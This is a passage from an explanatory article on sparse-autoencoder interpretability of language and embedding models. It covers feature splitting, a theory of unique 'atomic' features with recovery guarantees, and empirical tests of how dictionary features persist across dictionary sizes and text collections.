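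Leask and colleagues looked for features that combine other features by training a second autoencoder on the directions learned by the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no dictionary size gives the single correct list of features, though they are unsure whether such a list exists.

Feature splitting can make two models appear to differ when they don't. If the small model's dictionary has separate entries for French and past tense, while the large model's dictionary has a single entry for French past tense, no one-to-one pairing will work well, even if an exact affine map connects the models' representations. Giving both dictionaries the same number of entries doesn't guarantee the same level of detail, because the large model may have more features to fit into them.

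### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that unstable dictionaries are compatible with a unique set of true features. The same three researchers had derived the bounds on how many features a model can store. They start from the LRH formula without its offset and write a model's vector for an input x as

f(x) = A z(x)

The columns of A are M directions of length 1, and z(x) lists the activations, of which none are negative and at most K are nonzero. They call these features atoms. The directions must also be different enough that

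‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ > 0 and every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This ensures that one can recover the activations. If z and z′ gave the same vector, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries and A would send it to zero, so the inequality would force the difference itself to be zero.

Their first theorem compares A with any other dictionary that meets the same kind of condition and reproduces every f(x) exactly. Suppose the other dictionary has m directions and uses at most k of them at once. It must be identical to A, apart from the order of its entries, if any of these holds:

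- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

For example, with a million atoms and at most 100 active at once, a dictionary with even one fewer entry must use at least 200 features on some input. Under these assumptions, sparsity removes the freedom to mix directions that Yao and colleagues pointed out.

The theorem requires every combination of K atoms to occur, with enough variety in activation strengths that the resulting lists don't fit into finitely many smaller subspaces. No finite collection of texts can satisfy this when K is at least 2, because each text accounts for only one point. Real language also rules out many combinations. The theorem doesn't show that atoms exist either, and Peng and colleagues note that its conclusion is so strong that one could take it as a reason to doubt the assumption.

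In practice, a dictionary is far too small to hold all the atoms and reproduces the states only approximately. The second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, with the atoms numbered from most to least common, and let

T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M

be the total probability of the atoms beyond the first m. A dictionary with m entries whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible then approximately contains every atom with

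pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. In words, a dictionary finds the most common atoms first, and a larger one adds rarer atoms to them. The proof assumes that no atom always comes with another, and that the dictionary may use as many features at once as the model does.

The guarantee covers few atoms. If the probabilities fall as 1/i², the number covered grows as the square root of the dictionary size m. Ignoring a constant factor, this is about 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 entries and 362 for one of 131,072. Dictionaries recovered many more in simulations by Peng and colleagues.

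### Testing the theory

The recovery principle predicts that a small dictionary's features should reappear in all larger ones, and that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features common in both. A version of the theorem for hierarchies also predicts that a large enough dictionary should contain both a general feature and its specific cases. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, by training dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on 90 million texts.

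In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 72.6% of the Gemini model's features and 69.4% of the Nemotron model's had a match in all five larger dictionaries. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions almost never reach. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist in the larger dictionaries, as predicted.

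The test of the second prediction used dictionaries of 16,384 entries trained on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions had matches across collections. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Principal components are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because each one can mix many features and changes when their frequencies do. Collections that cover the same subjects might also produce stable directions that aren't atoms.

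The third test used features with known hierarchies, such as places and biological species. On average, the two largest dictionaries recovered both general and specific features best. Some general features disappeared at middle sizes and returned at larger ones. In the 512-entry dictionary for Gemini, one feature for the initial letter "a" was active on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab". At 2,048 entries, the corresponding feature was active on only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" feature was active on 87%. In much larger dictionaries, a single feature again detected the letter well.

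This splitting disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many features at once as the largest ones. That fits the example of languages and tenses, where combined entries are useful only because they reduce the number of active features. Feature splitting may therefore result partly from allowing too few features to be active at once.

The persistence of about 70% and the 30% to 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found measure different things. Peng and colleagues started from small dictionaries, which should contain mostly common features, and looked for partners in larger ones. Paulo and Belrose compared large dictionaries of equal size, required the encoder directions to match as well, and studied components inside language models. They found that overlap falls with dictionary size, which fits the recovery principle because larger dictionaries contain more rare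 features. They also found that the most frequently active features had partners in all nine dictionaries, which fits the principle too. But many unmatched features were active more often than the matched ones, which the principle doesn't predict.

Peng and colleagues ran their three main tests on two models, but each test compared dictionaries within one model and did not match features between the two. Under the theory, each model's atoms are unique if they exist, but two models may or may not have the same atoms.

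It would, however, make an exact linear map more informative. Suppose a matrix L maps every state of the small model to the matching state of the large one, and never maps two different states to the same one. The large model's state is then L A z(x), so the columns of LA, rescaled to length 1, form a dictionary for the large model. If the theorem's conditions hold, it is the only efficient dictionary, and the two models have the same atoms. The maps that researchers have fitted between language models are too inaccurate for this argument to apply directly.

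The recovery principle also suggests a direct test. How common a feature is depends mainly on the text, so if a small and a large model have the same common features, small dictionaries for both should contain them. A researcher could train a 4,096-entry dictionary on a small and a large Pythia model, pair the features by their activations on several million tokens, and compare the share that match with the share that match between two dictionaries trained on the same model.
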